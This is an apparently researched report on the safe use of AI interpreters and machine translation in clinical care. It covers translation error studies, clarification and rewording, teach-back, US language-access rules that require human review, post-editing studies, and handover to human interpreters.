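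Before the conversation starts, the patient should hear that software will translate, that it can make mistakes she and the doctor may both miss, and that she can have a human interpreter instead. Her consent has to cover all three points. If the software translates this explanation, an error could mislead her about what she is agreeing to, so the hospital should have a professional record it once in each language. Asking for consent only at the start of a visit is also not enough, because the preferences of Ortega's patients shifted so much with the subject. A patient who is happy with software for a discussion of her wound dressing may want a person for her biopsy result, so she needs a button to request one at that moment.

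## Asking for clarification and rewording the message

A nurse who holds back a message that may be mistranslated still needs something to tell the patient. The clinician who wrote the message can often help in seconds, by answering a question about what it means or by approving a plainer version for the software to translate. Both change the original message, so they work best when the original caused the error. They help much less when the software has no correct word in the patient's language.

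### Two meanings of "paraphrase"

An AI interpreter can paraphrase a doubtful sentence by proposing a new wording of the original to the author and translating it once the author agrees. It can also paraphrase without consulting the author, by replacing the doubtful part of the translation with something vaguer or more ordinary.

An approved rewording can be faithful because the person who wrote the message judges whether it still says the same thing. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions put to language models, sets two requirements that also suit medical messages. A clarified version must allow only one answer, and it must keep the original meaning. If someone asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, adding "the 1967 animated film" makes clear which version they mean. Asking who voiced Mowgli in that film is just as clear, but it is a different question.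 Similarly, rewording "strict non-weight bearing" as "rest your left leg" gives a clear instruction, but a different one.

Silent smoothing is tempting in live speech because stopping to ask takes time. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) gives a sample instruction for a live system to follow when its confidence falls below a set level. The system should prefer a cautious paraphrase and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words. If the doubtful part of the ankle instruction were the "non-", leaving it out would tell the patient to put weight on her leg. Fantinuoli offers the sample only as an illustration, and also wants systems to admit a mishearing and ask the speaker to repeat or rephrase.

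Smoothing out odd phrasing in a message breaks the accuracy rule that human interpreters must follow. It also removes a sign that might have made the patient suspect a mistranslation, even though the error may remain.

*Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) lists simplifying tangled sentences and making implied meanings explicit among human interpreters' techniques. For example, if a guest is asked whether they are coming to a party and replies "I have to work", the interpreter may say "No, I have to work". Adding an implied answer like this is risky in a clinic. If a doctor asks a patient whether she is taking her tablets and she replies "They make me sick", she may have stopped taking them, or she may be taking every one and feeling ill. An interpreter that adds "No" would give the doctor an answer the patient did not give.

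### What went wrong in Amharic and Tigrinya

The study that reported the "strict weight bearing" error also tested whether rewording helps. Nigatu and colleagues translated 1,000 English sentences with Google Translate, 500 into Amharic and 500 into Tigrinya. Half came from World Health Organization web pages and half from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their judgements.

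To get a wide range of errors, the team translated candidate sentences into each language and back, then chose some that came back nearly intact, some partly changed and some badly changed. Because the sample was deliberately varied, a hospital can't use the error rates to estimate how often Google Translate fails on ordinary sheets.

Nigatu and colleagues sorted the errors into six kinds. The last column of the table lists suggested rewordings that a clinician might approve. The study did not test these rewordings.

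| Kind of error | English | Translation | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms and procedures | antibiotics | insecticide | None, if the system lacks the word |
| Omission | amoxicillin 500 mg twice daily | 500 mg twice daily, with no drug named | Put the drug's name on its own line |
| Words with several meanings | stool | a small chair | "bowel movement" |
| Word order and tense | you required a transfusion | you will require a transfusion | "You had a transfusion in hospital" |
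| Figurative language | wean down this medication | cut off breasts | "Reduce this medicine gradually" |
| Units | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms | Give the weight in kilograms |

Medical terms and procedures caused most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" into Tigrinya as "insecticide", which was especially dangerous. One patient's instructions said she had received insecticide through a drip and was going home with more to take by mouth. Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones, because the missing words were often a negation, a drug name or a whole phrase.

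Across both languages, 46.6% of the discharge sentences failed to keep their meaning in translation, compared with 38.5% of the WHO's public health sentences. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, one WHO sentence and 7.75% of the discharge sentences contained life-threatening errors.

### Two remedies and a weak translator

Nigatu and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the translations without changing Google Translate. First, they had a large language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reword each English sentence following guidelines for medical translation, which call for active verbs and no figurative language. Second, they translated through Arabic, which is related to both languages and has far more training text. In a pilot with 50 sentences, only 6% of the Arabic translations were inadequate.

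Each remedy fixed some errors. Rewording replaced "adhesions", which Google Translate had rendered as glue, with "tissue bands", and converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms. Translating through Arabic corrected the sentence in which a "progressing" disease had become an improving one, because the Arabic version made the meaning of "progressing" clear.

But neither remedy helped when Google Translate lacked a word, so "antibiotics" still came out as "insecticide" both times. The language model also added facts. The original mentioned a "stump" without naming the limb, but the model's version referred to the remaining part of the patient's hand. No clinician approved the new wordings, and a quick check by the surgeon would probably have caught that addition.

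The gains were small. For discharge sentences, rewording cut high-risk errors in Amharic by 3.6 percentage points (9 of 250 sentences), and the Arabic detour cut them in Tigrinya by 6.8 points (17 of 250). Both languages had started with high-risk errors in more than 17% of sentences, so more than one sentence in ten would still have contained one. Life-threatening errors became rarer but did not disappear. Nigatu and colleagues conclude that such remedies do not effectively reduce clinical risk when the system translates poorly. That is slightly stronger than their numbers, which show some reduction, but it is right for a hospital deciding whether rewording can make translation safe in a language the system handles poorly.

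Research on general text supports this. Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 21 ways of rewriting English before translation, and simplifying it worked best. Their strongest method kept a simplified sentence only if a quality estimation model scored its translation higher than the original's. On an automatic scale where 1 is best, this raised the score for German translations from 0.898 to 0.922 and for Hebrew from 0.320 to 0.363. Hebrew improved more but still scored very badly.

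Ki and Carpuat also compared simplifying the English with simplifying the finished translation, which is close to silent smoothing. Simplifying the English raised the scores in German, Russian and Chinese. Simplifying the translation lowered them in German and Chinese and raised them less in Russian. So besides hiding the doubt, smoothing may not even improve the translation.

Their results also support asking the author to approve each rewording, because the rewritten sentences that were easiest to translate tended to lose more of the original meaning. Human raters gave 90 ratings comparing 30 simplified sentences with the originals. They judged that the new sentence captured the meaning fully in 55 ratings, mostly in 27, and only partly or not at all in 8. A surgeon would not accept a rewording that only mostly captured the meaning of an instruction about a healing bone.

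### When a question to the clinician helps

Whether the software should ask for clarification depends on why it is unsure. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) separates uncertainty about what the speaker meant from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. Asking the speaker can resolve only the first kind.

The test used English sentences with two possible French translations. For example, the trunk in "There, on the trunk" could be part of a car or a large storage box. Without clarification, the models picked the intended translation half the time, the same as guessing. After receiving the answer to a clarifying question, GPT-3 picked correctly 85.8% of the time, but two versions of LLaMA-2, which translated poorly, fell to 43.2% and 40.9%. These models are old, but the result matches the Tigrinya one, since a clear answer is of little use to software that can't translate it.

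Three gaps in a discharge sheet are well suited to questions:

- A word may have several meanings, like the "hold" that Google Translate mistook for "continue". The question can be "Does 'hold' mean stop taking it until told otherwise?"
- A dose may be missing. "Take amoxicillin twice daily" can go into perfect Tigrinya and still leave the patient guessing how many capsules to swallow. The software should ask for the amount and never fill in the usual one.
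- An abbreviation may be unfamiliar or have several meanings. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or morphine sulfate, and only the author can be sure which.

The "stump" sentence also needed clarification, but the language model guessed which limb was meant instead of asking. By contrast, asking a surgeon what "antibiotics" means would waste time, because the surgeon would answer "antibiotics". A pharmacist or translator has to supply the translation.

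### Getting the software to ask

Language models seldom ask for clarification unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" when several films have an Annie. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when told to answer the questions, they answered directly more than 95% of the time, and no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

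Adding relevant background text made the models ask for clarification even less often. If translation models behave the same way, connecting an AI interpreter to the patient's record could make it more confident without clarifying what the doctor meant. The models in the study were GPT-4.1 and older, and they were answering questions rather than translating, so a hospital should check how often its own product asks. Designers can also run a separate check for ambiguity before translation, rather than rely on the translating model to ask. That check needs care too, because many of the models also labeled clear questions ambiguous.

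It is still hard to tell which sentences need a clarifying question. Zhang and Choi compared four methods on their translation test, including one that had the model write a clarifying question, sample ten possible answers and measure how much they differed. None did much better than chance at picking the sentences whose translations would improve after a question (an AUC of 0.37 to 0.55). For medical text, a fixed list of risky words and abbreviations is a sensible starting point for deciding when to ask.

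At least one commercial translator already asks users to clarify what they mean. In March 2025, DeepL launched a feature that asks about words with several meanings, gender, numbers, abbreviations and specialised terms, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). DeepL's *Clarify* page describes it for English and German, but hospitals most need help with other languages. DeepL's *How we made Clarify* reports that early versions took 20 seconds to produce questions and the released one takes about two. The feature also groups questions so that users don't answer the same one repeatedly. A medical product would have to group more cautiously, since a patient's instruction sheet may use "hold" to mean keeping one tablet under the tongue and not taking another until Friday.

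Neither DeepL page gives figures for how much the questions improve accuracy, and users may not want to answer them. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) reports that users rarely used that system's tools for resolving ambiguity and overwhelmingly preferred automatic output, even when it was imperfect. Some of those tools asked users to choose between words in the target language, which a clinician couldn't do. A one-tap question in English while the doctor is still typing takes much less effort to answer, and the surgeon sees it before the next operation.

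### A system that waits for approval

*A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings* (Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019) describes BabelDr, an interpreting tool built by Geneva University Hospitals and the University of Geneva. The doctor speaks freely, and the software finds the closest match among about 25,000 set sentences that human translators have already translated into languages including Tigrinya, Dari and Albanian. For example, "Is your temperature high?" becomes "Do you have fever?" The doctor sees the matched sentence and must accept it before the patient hears the translation.

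In the test, 12 doctors used BabelDr to question two people acting as Arabic-speaking patients, one with a bladder infection and one with kidney stone pain. All 24 interviews led to the correct diagnosis, although in some the doctor also listed other possibilities. In the bladder infection interviews, doctors spoke a median of 28.5 sentences and approved a median of 19.5 for translation. Half of the doctors felt constrained by the tool, and some thought they couldn't ask enough questions.

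The test was easy because the doctors knew in advance that the complaint was back pain, both illnesses were common, and there was no other tool for comparison. The method still avoids the insecticide problem, because a translator chose the Tigrinya words beforehand, but it can't handle a message that nobody anticipated. For a discharge sheet, a hospital could use set sentences for common instructions and machine translation, with approved rewording, for the rest.

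### Rewording the ankle instruction

For the ankle patient's doubtful line, the AI interpreter could show the surgeon this:

> The Tigrinya translation of "strict non-weight bearing, left leg" may mean the opposite. Should I send "Do not put any weight on your left leg" instead?

The new sentence replaces hospital shorthand with ordinary words and expresses the negation as a separate word, which software is less likely to drop. The word "any" keeps the meaning of "strict". "Try to keep weight off your left leg" would be as easy to translate but less strict. The surgeon may also notice an omission and add "not even your toes", because some patients with leg injuries are allowed to rest their toes on the floor and this one is not. If the original had not named the leg, the software would have to ask which one rather than take it from elsewhere in the record.

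The surgeon's approval covers only the English, so the software must translate the new sentence and run the same checks again. If the new version fails too, further rewording is unlikely to help, because the problem is probably the software's Tigrinya.

### What teach-back can and can't show

Once the reworded message passes, the nurse can use teach-back by asking the patient to explain it in her own words. The nurse corrects any misunderstanding and asks again until the patient's account is right. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends opening with a remark that focuses on good communication between the two of them, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

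The systematic review *Teach-back* found the method effective in 95% of the studies it covered, but most of those studies measured learning immediately afterwards rather than weeks later at home. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* adds that many studies combined teach-back with other teaching and seldom checked whether staff carried it out properly.

An AI interpreter usually translates the patient's answer with the same software that may have mistranslated the instruction. If each translation is either right or reversed, there are four possible outcomes. The last column assumes that the software reverses one message in ten in each direction and that the two errors are independent.

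| Instruction | Patient's reply | What the nurse hears | Visits in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | She will keep her weight off the leg | 81 |
| Reversed | Right | She will put weight on it | 9 |
| Right | Reversed | She will put weight on it | 9 |
| Reversed | Reversed | She will keep her weight off the leg | 1 |

Under these assumptions, teach-back is very useful. It catches nine of the ten reversed instructions but also raises nine false alarms, and only one of the 82 reassuring answers is wrong.

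Teach-back relies on translation errors in one direction being independent of errors in the other, and they may not be. A system that turns "antibiotics" into the Tigrinya for "insecticide" may also turn that Tigrinya word back into "antibiotics". The patient would repeat that she must take her insecticide twice a day, and the nurse would hear "antibiotics". Back-translation can hide a mistake in the same way. Errors can also build up over a two-way conversation, as *Evaluating the Usefulness of Translation Technologies for Emergency Response Communication* found when ambulance staff and patients tried Google Translate in simulated emergencies.

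The nurse can check the translation without relying on the software by asking the patient for an action instead of a sentence. The patient could read the printed line about her leg and then show how she will get from the chair to the door. If she puts her left foot down, something is wrong, even if the translation on the screen looks right. The patient should work from the printed sheet because a correct spoken explanation can hide an error in the line she will read again at home. For medicines, she could pick out the box and count the tablets for one dose. BabelDr uses a similar method, in which patients answer by nodding or pointing. The thesis *Evaluating Large Language Models for Low-Resource Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) explores pictograms for the same purpose.

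Patients can't demonstrate that they understand many instructions, such as to come back if a wound begins to smell or to stop a medicine if a rash appears. If software translates a patient's answer about these instructions, the nurse can't be sure what the patient understood and needs someone who speaks both languages to listen to the answer.

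## Handing the message to a human translator or interpreter

When a nurse can't tell through the software what the patient understood, she needs someone who knows both languages. In the United States, the law often requires a qualified person to check a machine translation even if the software flags no uncertainty.

### When US law requires a human

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every American hospital. The government's rules extend its ban on national origin discrimination to people who speak little English. The rule on language services is 45 CFR 92.201, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

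The rule requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

A discharge sheet usually meets more than one of the conditions for human review. The dose has to be right, "hold" doesn't have its everyday meaning, and "non-weight bearing" is a technical term. The requirement depends on the kind of message, so a hospital can't skip the review because a quality estimation model gave the sheet a high score. A detector can only help the translator decide where to look first.

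The rule may not cover an appointment reminder. For such messages, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) advises hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The office that enforces the rule, the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), wrote this letter to explain the rule, but the letter is not binding.

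The eCFR's *Definitions* defines a qualified translator as someone who has shown that they can write and understand both languages, translates accurately and impartially, and follows translators' ethics. A separate category, qualified bilingual staff, covers only employees who speak directly with patients. A nurse who grew up speaking Tigrinya therefore can't approve a Tigrinya sheet unless she has shown that she meets the translator's standard. The Office for Civil Rights does not accept an employee's own word that she is fluent.

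The definitions do not explain what "reviewed" means. A translator who skimmed a sheet would arguably have reviewed it, so a hospital that wants a careful comparison with the English has to require one in its own procedure.

In an emergency, human review of a machine translation can come after it is used. The Office for Civil Rights gives the example of an ambulance technician who must treat a patient immediately and has no other language help. The technician may reasonably use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable, so the crew has to keep a copy of what the software translated.

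### Whether the rule covers live AI interpreting

The rule defines machine translation as "text-based", "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". An AI interpreter that turns speech into text, translates the text and reads out the result fits this definition fairly well. A newer system that converts speech directly into speech might not.

*What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), a brief for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, counts speech-based translation as covered. The ambulance example supports this reading because the technician is talking to a patient. However, the rule uses "translation" for writing and "interpretation" for speech, and the letter says that problems with AI most often arise with documents.

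A hospital gains little by winning this argument, because the rule separately requires it to offer a qualified interpreter whenever the patient needs interpreting. A qualified interpreter must follow interpreters' ethics, including confidentiality. An AI interpreter that never admits a mistake would not meet the ethical codes that human interpreters follow, even if its vendor claims that it qualifies because the definition of an interpreter, unlike the requirement for translation review, does not include the word "human".

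If the rule does cover live AI interpreting, a human interpreter would have to listen in to review a consent discussion as it happens, so the hospital might as well have that person interpret. Roat recommends that hospitals ask vendors how an on-demand service would provide human oversight. Next-day transcript review alone is an acceptable answer for emergencies but not for a planned consent discussion.

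### Enforcement in 2026

The machine translation rule has remained in place through several changes in federal policy. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rules that extended protections against sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) notice does not list 92.201 among the affected provisions. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, and the requirement for human review was still in the regulations on 20 July.

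President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language did not remove hospitals' duties either. Youdelman and de Kervor point out that it applies only to federal agencies. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* also says that Section 1557 remains in effect, but that agencies may cut back their own language resources.

A change HHS made in July 2026 may matter more. The department ended liability for unintentional discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an older law that also covers recipients of federal money, although it can still use statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change is limited to Title VI.

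The language rule under Section 1557 requires a hospital to take reasonable steps, so a hospital that sends out unreviewed Tigrinya sheets would be breaking it even if it didn't intend to discriminate. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, which a hospital's lawyers could use to argue that intent matters.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights still pursues some failures of communication. In September 2026, it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026). That was a disability case, so it is weak evidence of how the office would treat a bad translation. More guidance may come from the SPEAK Act, a 2026 law that requires HHS to advise on language services in telehealth, according to Slator's *New US Federal Law Mandates HHS Guidance on Telehealth Language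 Access* (2026).

Hospitals also face malpractice claims, whether or not the government acts. Youdelman and de Kervor cite 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved significant language barriers and cost over $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them, the providers had not used competent interpreters.

Outside the United States, a hospital may set a similar limit through its own policy. For example, Monash Health in Melbourne still uses professional interpreters for complex and sensitive conversations during its AI trial.

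### The Boston study of post-editing

The rule allows the machine to write the first draft. In post-editing, a professional translator corrects that draft before the patient sees it, which should be faster than translating from scratch. Brewster and colleagues tested whether post-edited translations are as good as those written from scratch.

Researchers took 20 sets of discharge instructions, averaging 75 words, that doctors at Boston Children's Hospital had typed for individual patients. They produced three versions of each in Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish. ChatGPT-4o (November 2024 version) wrote the first, a professional translator wrote the second from scratch, and another professional made the third by correcting ChatGPT's draft.

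Forty-two bilingual raters (12 linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers) scored the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been made. Each language had six to eight raters. All raters scored meaning, severity of errors and overall quality, but only the linguists scored adequacy and fluency.

Post-editing improved the Armenian translations most. ChatGPT's unedited drafts averaged 2.4 for overall quality, the professional translations 3.6 and the post-edited drafts 3.9. In Bengali, ChatGPT's unedited drafts had already matched the professional translations, and the post-edited drafts were rated higher than both. Across all languages, raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

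Post-editing took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. The saving varied widely:

| Language | From scratch, minutes | Post-editing, minutes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 | 81% |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 | 14% |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 | 44% |
| Simplified Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 | 61% |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 | 81% |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 | 45% |

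The study was small and came from one children's hospital. The researchers made up to 60 comparisons with the professional translations without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the significant differences may be due to chance. The gain in Armenian was 0.3 points and might not appear again with translators from another agency. But the main finding, that edited drafts were about as good as professional translations, held in most languages and on most measures.

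### Did the Somali editing go too fast?

ChatGPT's Somali and Armenian drafts were the worst among the six languages, yet editing the Armenian took 11.2 minutes and the Somali 3.9. Editing the Spanish drafts took 9.0 minutes, although they were already about as good as professional translations. If editors spend their time on mistakes, the Somali drafts should have taken longer than the Spanish ones.

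The edited Somali translations also scored lower than the professional ones for adequacy and fluency, though the scores were still high. An editor who polished the Somali without comparing it with the English would have raised fluency but not adequacy. The lower scores on both measures suggest that the editor left much of ChatGPT's wording unchanged.

Other results point the other way. The Somali raters gave edited and professional translations nearly the same score for meaning (4.0 and 3.9), and severity and overall quality were also similar. The lower marks for adequacy and fluency came from only two linguists. Arabic editing was even faster, at 3.5 minutes, and the edited translations matched the professional ones in overall quality. Different linguists did the editing and the translating, so one may have worked faster than the other.

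I would still take the two linguists' marks seriously, because adequacy measures whether anything is missing. A clinician may think a sheet conveys the right message even though it is missing a clause about when to come back. Brewster and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely too much on a machine's draft.

A better test would have the same translators edit drafts of some sheets and translate others from scratch, in varied order. The researchers would then mark every error in the drafts and count how many survived editing. If the edited sheets contained errors that the translators rarely made when working from scratch, the drafts would be the likely cause.

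A hospital can run a simpler check by planting errors in 20 Somali translations and mixing these into an editor's ordinary drafts. An editor who missed several would need more time or different instructions. Even one who caught all 20 could be missing up to about 14% of such errors, so the hospital would have to repeat the check. It should correct the planted errors before any sheets reach patients.

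Better drafts may make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, because a translator who has approved 50 clean sheets in a row may read the next one more quickly than a translator who finds a mistake in every second sentence.

### What triggers a handover

Even where the law does not demand a person, the hospital should hand a message over in these cases:

- The hospital has tested the software in the patient's language and blocked it.
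- The message belongs to a group that the hospital reserves for people, such as consent discussions.
- A doubtful line has failed the checks again after the clinician approved a new wording.
- The patient's explanation or demonstration does not match the instruction.
- The patient or the clinician asks for a person.

When interpreting speech, the software should also hand over to a human if it has asked a speaker twice to repeat the same remark and still can't understand it. A third request would probably only tire the patient.

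The staff then have to call the right kind of person, since the US rule sets separate standards for interpreters and translators. If the nurse phones an interpreter, the interpreter can tell the ankle patient to keep her weight off the leg, but her printed sheet will still have the opposite instruction. The nurse has to cross out or replace that line before the patient leaves.

If the interpreter joins by phone or video, the US rule requires clear sound and staff who know how to set up the equipment. Video must also be free of lags and irregular pauses. A relative may interpret in only two cases. In an emergency, a relative may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or adds to what was said. A relative may also interpret if the patient asks for them in private, with a qualified interpreter present.

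### What the interpreter sees and the patient hears

The interpreter needs the original message, the software's translation and the reason for the doubt. As in the Harborview check, the interpreter should read the Tigrinya before seeing the English. For the ankle patient, the handover could go like this:

1. The interpreter reads the Tigrinya line alone and says in English what it tells the patient to do.
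2. The screen then shows the surgeon's English and the reason for the doubt, such as "Our back-translation lost the word 'not'."
3. The interpreter corrects the line if necessary and reads the rest of that section against the English, because a flag on one phrase can draw attention away from an error in the next.
4. The interpreter gives the patient the instruction aloud, explains that the earlier version may have been wrong, and asks her to repeat it in her own words.
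5. The nurse replaces the printed line with wording that a qualified translator has approved.

Teach-back is much more informative at the fourth step, because the software no longer translates both the instruction and the reply.

If the software misunderstood the patient's last answer, it may have misunderstood earlier ones too. A human interpreter who takes over partway through a conversation should therefore first go back over the facts the doctor will act on, such as allergies, current medicines and when the pain began. This takes a few minutes, and the US rule already calls for it when a qualified interpreter takes over from a relative in an emergency.

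The patient should know why everyone has stopped talking. A message that a professional has recorded in advance could tell her:

> We are calling a person who speaks Tigrinya, because the computer may have made a mistake. Please stay in the chair and keep your left foot off the floor until they join us.

If the ward knows the usual wait, the message should give it, since a patient who expects to wait ten minutes is more likely to stay than one who doesn't know how long it will be. She may also refuse the interpreter, because the US rule doesn't oblige anyone to accept language help. The staff should then ask why and offer another interpreter if she objects to this one.

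### What the hospital records

For each handover, the hospital should keep the original message, the doubtful translation, the reason for the doubt and the corrected version. It should also record who made the correction, when staff asked for help and when the human translator or interpreter joined. If they find that the translation was right, the hospital should record that too, because a detector that raises many false alarms needs a different cut-off.

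The hospital can also use this record to find other patients whose sheets contain the same error, for instance by searching for every Tigrinya sheet with "non-weight bearing" since the last software update.

Roat asks hospitals to consider how patients can refuse the collection and storage of their data without penalty. A patient who refuses to have a visit recorded should still be able to use an interpreter, so the handover must also work from what the clinician and patient can tell the interpreter directly.

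The sheet itself should show whether a person has checked it. The *Section 1557 Checklist* (2025) from MasterWord, a company that sells language services, recommends labelling translations this way for clinicians and patients. Without a label, a doctor on the next ward can't tell an edited sheet from an unedited one.

### How long people wait

The times in the Boston study cover only the translators' work, not the time a sheet spends waiting for a translator. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals' current systems may deliver a written translation in 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but more commonly take several days. If a sheet waits two days, saving the translator ten minutes hardly helps the patient.

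Post-editing becomes useful on the day of discharge if a translator is on call. The median sheet in the Seattle study had 243 words. At the Boston speeds, assuming that time grows in proportion to length, translating it from scratch would take about 55 minutes and editing a draft about 23. The patient could reasonably wait for the edited draft while a pharmacist fills her prescription.

Live interpreters can join by phone. At the prices Haynes reports, a five-minute call about one doubtful line costs 10 to 25 dollars. The wait depends on the language and the hour, and an average across all calls will mostly reflect the wait for Spanish. A hospital should measure the wait for each language separately, including at night, before it promises clinicians that an interpreter is a few minutes away.

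Some patients need relay interpreting, in which one interpreter works between the patient's language and an intermediate language, and another works between that language and English. The American Translators Association's *ATA Call to Action Language Access in Health Care* (2022) estimated that greater Los Angeles has more than 250,000 speakers of Zapotec, an Indigenous language of Mexico, and that nearly all Zapotec patients need relay through Spanish. If each interpreter were independently available half the time, both would be available at the same time only a quarter of the time.

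Failing to find a human translator or interpreter can cause severe harm. KFF Health News' *Language Service Cutbacks Raise Fear of Medical Errors, Misdiagnoses, Deaths* describes a woman with coronavirus symptoms who died in Brooklyn in 2020 after missing timely treatment because emergency staff could not communicate with her in Hungarian.

### Scarce interpreters and weak software

The main objection to relying on handover is that human translators and interpreters are hardest to find in the languages that software translates worst. In the Seattle study, even a perfect detector would have sent nearly every Somali sheet to a translator, but only about a quarter of the Spanish ones, so handing over only those sheets would have saved most of the Spanish translators' time and almost none of the Somali translators'. The Spanish translators couldn't use the extra hours to work in Somali, although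 the hospital could spend the money it saved on more Somali translation.

The shortage also affects privacy. The Office for Civil Rights advises hospitals to look for a different interpreter if the interpreter and the patient know each other. In a city with a few hundred Tigrinya speakers, the only interpreter on duty may be the patient's neighbour. A phone interpreter in another state is less likely to know the patient.

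Post-editing could help scarce translators finish more work, but how much more depends on the language. In seven hours, a translator working at the Boston speeds could finish about 20 short Somali instructions from scratch or more than 100 by editing. In Armenian, the figures would be about 32 and 37. So the method offers the most extra capacity in Somali, where the evidence that editors check carefully enough is weakest.

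Whether to accept that trade depends on what the other 80 Somali patients would otherwise get. If they would go home with a sheet in English, a slightly less complete Somali one is clearly better. If they could get a careful translation the next morning, the answer also depends on the sheet, because advice about bathing can wait until then and instructions for a blood thinner due that night can't. The hospital should order the queue by how badly an error could hurt the patient and how soon she will act on the instruction, and give the most dangerous sheets the slower check.

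Human translators and interpreters can also make serious errors in these languages, as the Seattle Somali sheets and the Amharic interpreter's results showed. Even when only one Amharic speaker is available, the hospital should ask about that person's training and use teach-back.

Money also limits the supply of interpreters. According to Youdelman and de Kervor, only 18 states reimburse language services in fee-for-service Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and in its counterpart for children. Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and most private insurers don't pay for them. But Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters during a hospital stay reduced readmissions, saving an estimated $161,404 a month per hospital after paying for the interpreting. That estimate comes from one study, and hospitals with fewer patients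 who need interpreters would save less.

Hospitals can share the interpreters and translators who are hardest to find. California's providers already buy most interpreting from a few large remote vendors and some local ones, according to the California Health Care Foundation (2026). A group of hospitals could pay one vendor to keep a Tigrinya interpreter and a Tigrinya translator on call for all of them, which none could justify alone. They could also agree on one translation of each common instruction, so that translators don't have to translate "Do not put any weight on your left leg" into Tigrinya again for each patient.

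## When to refuse, and when a doubtful translation is better than none

Sometimes no interpreter or translator can help in time, and staff have to choose between a translation they doubt and no translation at all. An AI interpreter can refuse to handle a whole language, a kind of message or a single sentence. The hospital can decide the first two before any patient arrives, but the software has to decide the third during the visit.

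Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, advise hospitals to start with the combinations of language and document that a model handles reliably. For example, a hospital might use a model for routine discharge summaries in Spanish but leave Korean consent forms for surgery to human translators. It can add harder documents as it collects corrected translations of them. This advice is about drafts that a translator will check, so the caution applies even more to text that nobody will check.

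It makes sense for an AI interpreter to refuse some kinds of message, even in a language it translates well, if a rare error would do great damage. Consent to an operation and a new dose of a dangerous drug are the clearest cases. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication*, the researchers asked clinicians who were trying out translation apps to avoid consent discussions and conversations likely to become emotional. Haynes describes a less strict approach at Opalite, which sells AI interpreting. Its system automatically flags medium- and high-risk content for human review.

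If the software refuses to translate a sentence, it must show that the sentence is missing. Otherwise, a patient whose sheet omits the line about her blood thinner will think she has the full instructions. The sheet should print the English line, with a professionally translated note telling her whom to ask about it.

### Refusing with a next step

Researchers who design models that can decline to answer usually assume that someone or something else will take over. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists a human expert, a more powerful model and further data collection as possible fallbacks. In a clinic, these would be an interpreter, a better translation program and a question to the doctor. If the screen only reads "Translation unavailable", the patient gets none of these and is no better off than without the software.

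When an AI interpreter refuses to translate, often nobody else takes over. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* describes an effort to increase the use of phone interpreters. The share of cases in which staff recorded whether they had used an interpreter rose from 10% to 76%, but staff used phone interpreters in only 18.6%. A refusal screen should therefore start a call to a phone interpreter automatically, so that a busy nurse doesn't have to look up the number.

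Taira and colleagues recommend writing the instructions in English and having a certified interpreter read them to the patient. She still takes home a page she can't read, but she has heard what it says and could record the interpreter on her phone.

### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers. If every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk.

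The 28 Chinese discharge sentences that Mehandru's team scored with COMET-QE, nine of them harmful, give a small example:

| Sentences withheld | Coverage | Harmful among those delivered |
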